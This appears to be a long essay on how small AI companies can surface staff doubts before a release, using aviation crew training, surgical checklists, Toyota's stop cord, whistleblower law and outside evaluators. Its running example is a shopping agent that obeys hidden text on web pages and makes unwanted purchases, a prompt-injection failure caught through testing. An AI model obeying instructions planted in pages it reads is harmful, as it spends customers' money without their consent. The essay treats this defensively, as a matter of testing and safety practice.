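Harmer suggested displaying the guidelines, making sure all staff felt comfortable making suggestions, and giving someone the job of calling out the time in an emergency. The timekeeper is the cleverest of these suggestions, because a nurse needs far less nerve to say "that's eight minutes below 40%" when that is her job than to tell a surgeon what to do.

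According to Martin Bromiley, nearly all clinicians who review the case say they wouldn't have done what those doctors did, yet most do the same when they face that emergency in a simulator. An engineer who is sure she would have spoken up at Ruth's launch meeting is probably a little overconfident too.

### How a fuel shortage led to crew training

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The other two members of the cockpit crew mentioned fuel several times on the cockpit recording, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979).

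When the captain planned on another 15 minutes, the flight engineer said "Not enough" and warned that it would run them low on fuel. He later said that they had "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain said okay and began discussing what to do if the gear folded on landing. The plane was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so they had less than 14 minutes left, but nobody stated the remaining fuel in minutes. When the first officer later said that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why.

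The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, but added that the other two flight crew members had either not fully grasped the danger or not got their concern across. It also said that when a captain takes a first officer's inaction as agreement, this reinforces the captain's mistake. The board wanted all airline crews to have assertiveness training.

This crash and NASA research into the causes of other crashes led to crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use everyone's knowledge and to question one another. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces CRM to a NASA workshop in 1979. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. Early courses borrowed from management training and used games such as "Lost on the Moon", and some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". Later courses dealt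 with flying and let crews practise in simulators.

Nobody can prove from accident rates that crew resource management (CRM) training works, because airliners crash too rarely and the courses vary too much. Helmreich and colleagues rely instead on observers in the cockpits of ordinary flights, who found that courses with simulator practice and refreshers changed how crews behaved. But when they surveyed pilots several years after training, acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped, even among those who had taken refreshers. A small group of pilots in every airline rejected the ideas, and remedial training had little effect on them. An airline can ground a captain like this, but most small AI teams have no similar power over a founder who rejects the same ideas.

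Later research suggests that juniors keeping quiet is only part of why accidents happen. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that someone had spoken up about a hazard in all but two. A single remark was enough to count, even if it came from the captain, and the sample leaves out every flight that a timely remark saved. The crews listened less to juniors than to seniors, and people spoke up less where crews listened badly, although this explained only about 4% of the variation between accidents.

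After crew resource management (CRM) was introduced in about 1981, listening improved in the cockpit transcripts from crashed flights, but mainly at airlines from countries where people defer less to rank. Crews also voiced fewer concerns than before. Noort and colleagues suggest this may be because crews had less need to repeat a concern when someone listened the first time, or because the flights on which CRM worked didn't crash and so left no transcript.

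### Challenges that grow firmer

A graded challenge gives people something to say after a hint has failed. One version, by the former airline captain Robert Besco, has four steps called probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning.

| Step | On flight 173 | On Ruth's team |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "How much fuel we got?" (said) | "Has everyone seen the three failed runs?" |
| Alert | "Fifteen minutes will run us low." (said, more or less) | "Hidden text made the agent buy things in 3 of 150 runs." |
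| Challenge | "We have 13 minutes of fuel. We need to turn for the airport now." (not said) | "That's over our limit, so I think we should wait two weeks." |
| Emergency warning | "Captain, I'm turning us towards the airport." (not said) | "I'm stopping the release." |

People tend not to get past the first rows of the table. In the interviews for *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, cancer ward staff who saw a colleague making a mistake often used questions, gestures and other signals, which didn't always work. They found it especially hard to speak when patients or relatives were present. An engineer may have the same difficulty at a demonstration for investors.

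A true answer to a question can also make things worse. In 2017 Air Canada flight 759 lined up to land in San Francisco on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, quote the radio exchange. The crew said they could see lights on the runway and asked whether they were cleared to land. The controller replied, correctly, that nobody else was on the runway, and the crew continued their approach. Then a pilot on the ground said "He's on the taxiway!", and the controller told the crew to abort the landing.

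The two-challenge rule limits how long someone can go on hinting. In aviation, a pilot who has challenged a dangerous action twice without a proper answer takes the controls. In medicine, the challenger usually goes to another senior person, since few nurses can take over an operation. In each challenge, the speaker says what they see and think, and asks a real question about what the other person thinks. One of the nurses might have said, "Her oxygen has been at 40% for six minutes and the tube isn't going in. I think she needs a surgical airway. What are you seeing that I'm not?"

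That question is more than politeness, because the challenger may be wrong. Pandolfo and colleagues point out that when a junior doctor offers a wrong diagnosis, a senior doctor listens well by disagreeing with it. The rule entitles Ruth to an answer that addresses the three failed runs, but the answer may be that the launch should go ahead.

### Results of speaking-up training

Training people to challenge has worked in some studies and not in others. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule, and in simulated operations the trainees challenged other doctors more often and more effectively after the training than before it. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, includes two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training and three in which more participants said they felt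 able to speak up.

Raemer and colleagues ran the stronger test, randomly assigning 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a speaking-up workshop either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that deserved a challenge. The anaesthetists who had already attended the workshop spoke up no more than the others.

Members of a small team would recognise the reasons the anaesthetists later gave for hesitating to challenge someone. They weren't sure there was a problem, respected the other person's experience, or expected trouble if they spoke up. Knowing the other person made speaking up harder for some and easier for others. A second opinion helped, much as an ally helped the students in Asch's experiments.

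*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* compares the two experiments but does not establish why their results differ. The trainees may have improved only because they had already been through one simulation, an explanation that random assignment rules out for the anaesthetists. Or perhaps people early in their careers change more easily. Even the trainees did worse than the researchers expected, since they knew they would have chances to practise speaking up.

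Assertiveness training also puts the burden on the person with the least power. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* makes this criticism and tries training the more powerful person instead. Obstetricians made deliberate mistakes in simulations, then reflected on how they discourage challenges. In a small AI team, the founder probably needs training more than the employees do.

### Checklists that make everyone speak

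A checklist can remove the need for courage by giving people a set turn to raise concerns. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, divided among pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each go through their concerns.

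Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

After the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied operations at 101 of them. They compared more than 100,000 operations from the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number from the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the complication rate barely changed.

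The two results are less contradictory than they look. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range excludes a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, but includes smaller falls that would still be useful. If the small observed difference was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the earlier study had no comparison hospitals and its staff knew that researchers were watching. A checklist alone also seems unlikely to prevent nearly half of all deaths. Other possible explanations are that Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with and that three months is a short time to change habits. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many staff had probably ticked the boxes without having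 the conversations. A Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015), which introduced the checklist to different specialties in random order, suggests that it can work. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

None of these studies measured whether people voiced more doubts. A smaller study, *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, asked about this for structured briefings that surgeons held during operations rather than before them. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses said they found it easier to speak up when surgeons held the briefings, while surgical trainees reported no change. Their ratings were already high, at about six out of seven, and all the results were self-reported.

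In a team like Ruth's, each person who worked on a release should have to answer three questions aloud just before it goes out: what did you test, what result can't you explain, and how would we switch this off? This takes about ten minutes and, unlike a checklist that the founder fills in alone, it prevents people from hiding a doubt just by staying silent.

### The cord above the production line

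On Toyota's production lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord or presses a button. A light shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes over. If they can't fix it before the car reaches the end of that section, the line stops until they do.

Unlike a challenge, pulling the cord takes effect without the worker having to convince anyone first; the worker only has to explain afterwards. A mistaken pull also usually wastes only a minute of somebody's time.

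Stopping work suits software rather well, in one respect better than the cases above. Flight 173 couldn't stop in mid-air, and Elaine Bromiley's doctors had to do something different, not just stop. But if a team keeps an agent on the company's own computers for another day, the agent will not spend any customer's money that day.

A right to stop work also lets people act on their doubts despite pluralistic ignorance, though it doesn't remove that ignorance. Ruth wouldn't need to know that five colleagues agreed with her, because she could stop the work even if none of them did. The right is less helpful to someone who has already dismissed her own doubt after seeing eight colleagues look calm.

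### Designing a stop right for a small team

A team of nine could adopt these rules. They are based on the evidence above, but no one has tried them as a set.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Anyone on the team. For each release, one named holder other than the founder must also approve it |
| What justifies a stop? | A missed limit, a planned test that nobody ran, a test that someone changed after seeing the result, or a result that nobody can explain |
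| How long does it last? | One working day. The holder can extend it to ten for a specific test |
| Who can lift it? | The person who stopped the release, or the holder together with an outside engineer chosen in advance. If the holder stopped it, the outside engineer can lift it |
| What protects the person? | A written rule that covers reviews, pay, dismissal and shares for a year |

Everyone on the team needs the right to stop work because nobody knows in advance who will notice a fault. If each of the eight employees is equally likely to spot it, a single holder of that right will be the one who does only one time in eight. But when everyone can act, each may leave it to somebody else, as the students in the smoke-filled room apparently did. A named approver can't leave it to others, because the release doesn't go out without her approval. That job should rotate among people who can read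 the test results.

A team member who stops a release has to name the puzzling result and say what would settle it, but doesn't have to show that the product is dangerous. Thiokol's engineers took on that impossible task before the Challenger launch.

The founder must not be able to lift a stop alone. Otherwise, the right to stop work is only a right to ask the founder to stop. A founder who owns the company can still abolish the rule, but the team can make that harder by setting up its release system to require two people's approval, with no administrator account that can bypass it. The founder would then have to override a colleague openly, in a dated written record.

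Protection for people who stop work has to cover what they are afraid of losing. For a year after a team member stops work, the founder should need an outside director's agreement to dismiss her or cut her pay. If she is dismissed anyway, she should still receive the shares due to her that year. An employment lawyer should draft this rule. It has to cover mistaken stops too, unless the team member was dishonest, because nobody can tell at the time which stops are mistaken.

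The right to stop work needs an exception for urgent repairs. If an AI agent is already overcharging customers, stopping work on the fix would prolong the harm. For a live product, the equivalent right is to switch off the faulty feature.

### An engineer stops a release

Suppose Ruth's team has called off the first launch, spent two weeks on the hidden-text problem and set a new launch for a Thursday at ten. The limit is still 1%, so the agent has to complete 300 test runs without once obeying hidden text, and it does.

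On Wednesday afternoon Tom, the engineer who ran the test, notices that 90 of the 300 runs finished in under two seconds, while the others took about forty. He asks the founder whether anyone changed the test site, and the founder says it's probably just loading faster. Tom says, "Two seconds isn't long enough for the agent to read the page. I don't think we can learn anything from those runs. What else could explain them?" The founder, who has a journalist calling at eleven the next day, says that no failures is no failures. Tom makes the same point again and gets much the same answer.

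He then posts a note to the whole team saying that he is stopping the release until the end of Thursday because 90 of the passes are unexplained. He will lift the stop if the logs show that the agent read those pages, or if it passes 90 new runs in which it reads them. Ruth, the holder for this release, withholds her approval.

The logs show that the test site had blocked the agent for making too many requests. In 90 runs the agent got an error page and bought nothing, but was marked as passing. The team had only 210 valid passes, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.4% at the same 95% confidence. Tom spaces out the requests and repeats the 90 runs, which takes a little over an hour. The agent passes them all. Tom lifts the stop at three on Thursday, and the company releases the agent on Friday morning.

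So the agent was fine, but Tom was still right to stop, because on Wednesday nobody knew what those 90 runs would show. If one of the repeats had failed, the true rate could have been as high as 1.6%, and the team would have had to postpone the launch again. It would be a bad mistake for the founder to say that Tom had lost the company a day and an interview for nothing. The founder should tell everyone that Tom was right, preferably before anyone has time to wonder, and fix the test so that an error page no longer counts as a pass.

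### Delays, and a right that nobody uses

Some founders will object to the rule because a small company can't lose many working days. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how long a stop lasts and how often one finds a serious fault. If a bad release takes 15 working days of repairs and apologies, a one-day stop saves time on average as long as more than 1 in 15 finds a fault that serious. For a ten-day stop, it would have to be more than 2 in 3. Anyone should therefore be able to stop a release for a day, but a longer stop should require a specific test.

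The calculation leaves out the harm a bad release does to customers, which would strengthen the case for stopping. It also leaves out deadlines. If a one-day delay means missing a payment the company needs to survive, the delay may set the company back by far more than a day. The founder should tell the team about such a deadline when setting the release date, so that they can finish testing earlier.

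A more serious objection is that nobody will use the right. In the formula adapted from Gavrilets and colleagues, a stop right raises what a doubter expects to achieve. With the earlier numbers, raising that from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the value of acting from −0.2 to 0.2, so she stops the release. But if the founder's temper raises the penalty for acting to 1.2, the value is −0.5 and she doesn't stop it. According to a much-repeated newspaper comparison from the 2000s, workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford truck plant in Michigan, who had the same right, pulled it twice. The usual explanation is mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

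A record of no stops is therefore as ambiguous as a run of launches without objections, though a long record is more informative. Say a team has made 20 releases without a stop, and one release in ten deserves one. If people stop 60% of the releases that deserve it, there's a 29% chance of seeing no stops. If they stop only 5%, the chance is 90%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now be about 76% sure that people barely use the right. A record of only three releases without a stop would be almost no evidence either way.

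A founder who wants to know sooner can run a drill, much as the obstetricians did with their deliberate mistakes. Everyone agrees beforehand that an outside engineer will put an obvious fault into the results of a practice release sometime in the next six months. If somebody stops the release, the team has seen that the right works and that nothing bad happened to the person who used it. If nobody does, the outside engineer should ask each person in private whether they noticed the fault and, if so, what kept them from stopping the release.

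## Routes for dissent outside the team

A founder can cancel a poll, overrule a vote or abolish a stop right, but can't dismiss a regulator. Outsiders can act when the founder won't, and they may know how other companies' products perform, which the team usually doesn't. But most outside routes work only if somebody decides to use them. Ruth thinks hardly anyone else is worried about the shopping agent, so she is unlikely to report it to an outsider.

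### Heart surgery on babies in Bristol

In September 1988 the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin started work at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital whose surgeons operated on babies' hearts. According to the *Final Report* (2001) of the public BRI Inquiry, he was immediately worried by how long the operations lasted and how long the children spent on a bypass machine, compared with similar surgery he had seen at the Brompton Hospital.

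In 1987 the unit recorded 7 deaths after 25 procedures on babies under one, and in 1988 it recorded 11 deaths after 29. Nobody could tell from those figures alone whether Bristol was doing badly, because such operations were dangerous everywhere. The BRI Inquiry notes that the unit's annual report for 1987 gave little cause for concern. Doctors who had never worked anywhere else could easily have thought that Bristol's long operations were normal.

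In 1987, before Bolsin raised the matter, Catherine Hawkins, a regional health manager, had taken her concerns to John Roylance, who ran the local hospitals. When Bolsin approached a professor of anaesthesia in 1989, the professor advised him to collect evidence. That was reasonable advice, but it took years to follow. In January 1995, doctors met the evening before an operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday, and only Bolsin opposed going ahead. Joshua died in surgery. The hospital then brought in outside experts, more than six years after Bolsin first became worried. A new surgeon took over that spring, and the death rate fell.

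*Bristol inquiry* (2001), a BMJ news report, gives the inquiry's estimate that 30 to 35 children who died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 would probably have survived elsewhere. The inquiry partly blamed a "club culture". One of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the hospital's medical director for a time, so a complaint about the surgery could end up with the person it was about, as most complaints do in a founder-led company.

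People outside the hospital heard about the problem too, but the inquiry found that national bodies were confused about which of them should monitor the quality of surgery, so each could leave it to another.

It's unclear how much of the silence at Bristol was pluralistic ignorance, since nobody recorded what the doctors thought their colleagues believed. A comparison with another hospital would have been useful either way, because it wouldn't have depended on colleagues' opinions. Ruth's team also needs an outside comparison, because nobody in the company knows whether three failures in 150 runs is unusually bad. Someone who has tested a dozen shopping agents would know.

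### Thirty people who did report

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Where the sources were unclear, the researchers gave a range, with the lower end excluding all the unclear cases and the upper end including them.

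| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| First told somebody inside it | 50% |
| Ended up telling somebody outside it | At least 83% |
| Risked losing social standing | 47–77% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The typical whistleblower was a well-educated, middle-aged employee of a very large organisation, and about 80% of the insiders were executives or in mid-level jobs. At least 87% had a moral motive, at least a third also seemed to have a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. A founder who finds out that a critic is angry about a missed promotion has therefore learned very little about whether the criticism is right.

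Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think the true share of whistleblowers who seek anonymity is higher, because cases with a named person make better news stories and are more likely to become famous. They also suggest that some whistleblowers were too distressed to think clearly about protecting themselves.

At half of these organisations, the whistleblower reported the problem internally before telling anyone outside, so for many people the outside route was a second attempt. It didn't always work any better. David Lochridge, whom OceanGate dismissed after he raised safety concerns about its Titan submersible, is in the sample, and his complaint to a US government agency didn't stop the dives.

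Like AIWI's catalogue of cases, the sample includes only people who spoke up, and mostly those whose reports had some effect. Beri and Baker also looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish. The data can therefore show that many people reported wrongdoing despite doubting that anyone would act, but not how many others had the same doubt and stayed silent.

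### What the law offers in a company of 12

Suppose a rival of Ruth's company has 12 employees. It built its shopping agent by fine-tuning an open-weight model, meaning it downloaded a model with public parameters and trained it further on its own data. Lena, an engineer there, finds the same hidden-text fault. The founder won't delay the launch, so Lena considers telling someone outside.

If the company is in California, the best-known law on the subject won't help her. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes about

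$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{9} = 4.2 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, which is about 240,000 times too few. The law does count a model's original training along with any fine-tuning, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it used that much computing power itself. Lena's employer would probably be exempt even if the model it downloaded had passed the threshold.

The strongest duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identified only one such company in January 2026, OpenAI. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but admitted that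 their models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

Working for a covered company wouldn't help Lena much either. If a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects employees who report it only if their job involves dealing with the risk of serious incidents. The danger must also be serious enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

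California's older, general whistleblower law is more useful to Lena because it covers employees of companies of any size. It protects her if she tells a government agency or a superior about something she reasonably believes is illegal. An agent that sometimes buys the wrong thing may not be illegal, but if the company's website promises that the agent never buys anything without permission, she could reasonably suspect false advertising.

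The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 generally requires companies to set up internal reporting channels only once they have 50 workers, so Lena's employer in Germany doesn't need one. But the directive's ban on retaliation applies to companies of any size. Under the German law that implements the directive, Lena can go straight to a reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice. If the company then dismisses her, it has to prove that her report wasn't the reason.

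She still has to report a suspected breach of law, not just a danger. The directive covers areas such as consumer protection, product safety and data protection, and since 2 August 2026 Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended it to breaches of that Act. The AI Act itself requires fairly little of an ordinary shopping agent beyond telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. Data protection law may be a better basis for her report, because the company has to keep personal data reasonably secure. Her agent holds customers' card details, and strangers' web pages can control it.

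| Lena's question | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Must my company have an internal reporting channel? | No | No |
| Can I report a suspected breach of law to the authorities? | Yes | Yes, in the areas the law covers |
| Am I protected if the danger breaks no law? | Generally not | Generally not |
| Would I be protected as a contractor? | Generally not | Yes |

A U.S. federal law could close some of these gaps. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced and sent to a committee on 15 May 2025. According to Sayidali and colleagues, its sponsors offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version seems to have become law by early December. The proposal would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it breaks a law.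 That could help an engineer worried about a medical chatbot, but it might not help Lena, because unwanted purchases are hard to describe as a danger to public safety.

### Agreements not to criticise a former employer

Some companies ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong one, though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. The agreement also forbade signers from mentioning that it existed. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

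Secrecy of that kind can produce pluralistic ignorance. Suppose two engineers left Ruth's company last year because they thought it was careless, and both signed an agreement like OpenAI's. Ruth sees only that two people who know the product well, and no longer depend on the founder, haven't criticized it. If she knew about the agreement, she could ignore their silence.

She also loses the outsiders who would be easiest to approach: former colleagues, who already know the product and could tell her they left over the same concern. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements also discourage current and former employees from making disclosures to the federal government.

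The law partly limits confidentiality agreements. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a contract can't take away the right to report. In California, an employer can't have a policy that stops employees from telling the authorities about suspected breaches of the law. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting securities violations to the SEC, which could matter if a founder has misled investors about test results. But none of these rules clearly protects an informal conversation with someone outside the company.

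A founder who wants to hear doubts shouldn't make employees' equity depend on their silence. If the company uses non-disparagement agreements, they should exclude safety concerns, and current staff should be able to read the standard wording.

### Evaluators and auditors at the largest companies

Large AI companies have begun to let outsiders look for problems themselves instead of waiting to be contacted. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of the evaluator METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR and three other organisations, which publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

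An outside evaluator embedded with a development team can ask engineers what worries them, so they can raise concerns without having to decide to become whistleblowers. The evaluator may also hear the same worry from several people who haven't told each other. That would make embedded evaluators one of the few outside routes that could reveal pluralistic ignorance, though the arrangement is too new for anyone to know whether it does.

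Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners were often afraid to speak up and too deferential to the banks. Outsiders who work inside a company can come to have the same reasons to stay silent as its employees.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until the end of January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would go further and embed government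 evaluators in AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

The new auditors fill a gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the policies often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. But an audit that checks whether a company followed its own procedure can easily miss a doubt that nobody wrote down, so an auditor would have to ask the staff about their doubts.

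Publishing a whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI did in 2024, is the easiest of these measures. It tells employees whom to contact and lets outsiders compare the policy with what the company does. A nine-person company could write one in an afternoon if it has someone to name as the contact.

### Contacts that a small company could afford

A small company is unlikely to have six resident evaluators. It could choose from several cheaper outsiders, although nobody has compared how well they work for AI teams.

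| Contact | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Can question the founder and ask for documents | A founder with most of the votes can usually remove them |
| Investor | Has influence over the next round of funding | May want the launch more than the founder does |
| Ombudsperson shared by several start-ups | Can notice the same fault at more than one company | Has no power beyond persuasion |
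| Adviser who polls the staff before each release | Asks everyone, including people who think they are alone | The company has to pay for each poll |

The first three routes rely on a team member contacting an outsider. If each of the six doubters on Ruth's team has a 5% chance of doing so, the same as her chance of speaking first in a meeting, the chance that at least one does is again 26%. If an adviser asks all six and each has a 70% chance of admitting her doubt, the chance that at least two do is about 99%. The 5% and 70% are guesses, but even if each doubter had only a 40% chance of answering honestly, the chance that at least two did would be 77%, still far higher than the chance that anyone contacts an outsider unprompted.

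Information escrows, which the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in 2012, could make the first method less lonely. An intermediary keeps a complaint sealed until somebody else makes a matching one. Ruth could leave her doubt with an ombudsperson, who would pass it on only if a colleague submitted the same one. If nobody does, she has lost nothing. But she still has to think it worth doing, and if each of the six has a 20% chance of using the escrow, the chance of a match is only 34%.

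A small company should therefore start with the adviser, ideally the same person who collects the answers to its polls. An independent director should receive the totals when the team does, so that the founder can't quietly ignore an awkward result. Directors also have a legal reason to want the totals. After contaminated ice cream from the American company Blue Bell killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that shareholders could sue the company's directors for having no system to keep the board informed about food safety.

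An ombudsperson shared by ten start-ups could provide an outside comparison, as the Brompton did for Bolsin. If two other companies have found that their agents obey hidden text, the ombudsperson could ask them for permission to tell Ruth's founder without naming them. The start-ups could also share the cost, and no single company could end the ombudsperson's income.

Employment contracts have to protect these routes, because the law may not. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to an agency or a superior, but has no provision for telling an outside adviser or an investor. The contract should name the contacts, allow staff to discuss any safety concern with them, and treat dismissal for doing so like dismissal for stopping a release.

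### The case against going outside

Founders worry, with some reason, that outsiders will leak. A public description of the hidden-text fault would show criminals how to use it before the company had fixed it. This is a good argument for giving engineers a confidential contact, which makes them less likely to go to a journalist. Governments can also take precautions, as SB 53 does by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law and directing officials to consider trade secrets before sharing those reports.

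Staff need to know in advance what they may share with an adviser outside the team. The dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals, which partly concerned contact with METR, shows how serious disagreements about sharing can become. A one-page list of what the adviser may see, such as test results but not customer data, would prevent many of them.

An outside route can also damage trust. Founders may feel betrayed when they learn that somebody went over their heads, and the rest of the team may wonder who it was. Introducing the contact before anyone has a complaint should help, as should a rule against trying to identify whoever used it. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly include such a rule. Some damage is probably unavoidable, though. A team that already talks frankly has less to gain from an outside contact and might reasonably settle for the director alone.

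False alarms are common in large whistleblower programmes. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. The other tips weren't all wrong, since awards depend on large penalties and often take years, but sorting through them takes a lot of work. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely succeed. That is easier to ensure in a small company, where the contact can only ask the founder for an explanation. If nine calls in ten come to nothing and each takes an hour of the founder's time, the founder spends ten hours for each useful warning.

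The adviser would also cost $6,000 a year, assuming six risky releases at $1,000 a poll. That is a lot for three founders working in a spare room, but not for a company that pays nine salaries. The company can save money by not running polls for minor updates.

If the founder refuses all of these arrangements, a worried employee can still take her concern outside the team, but she should see an employment lawyer before she sends anyone a document. The lawyer has to keep the conversation confidential and can tell her which disclosures the law protects. She should also ask a colleague or two what they think of the release. If they agree with her, they can approach the founder or a regulator together, so that she isn't the only one who could face retaliation.
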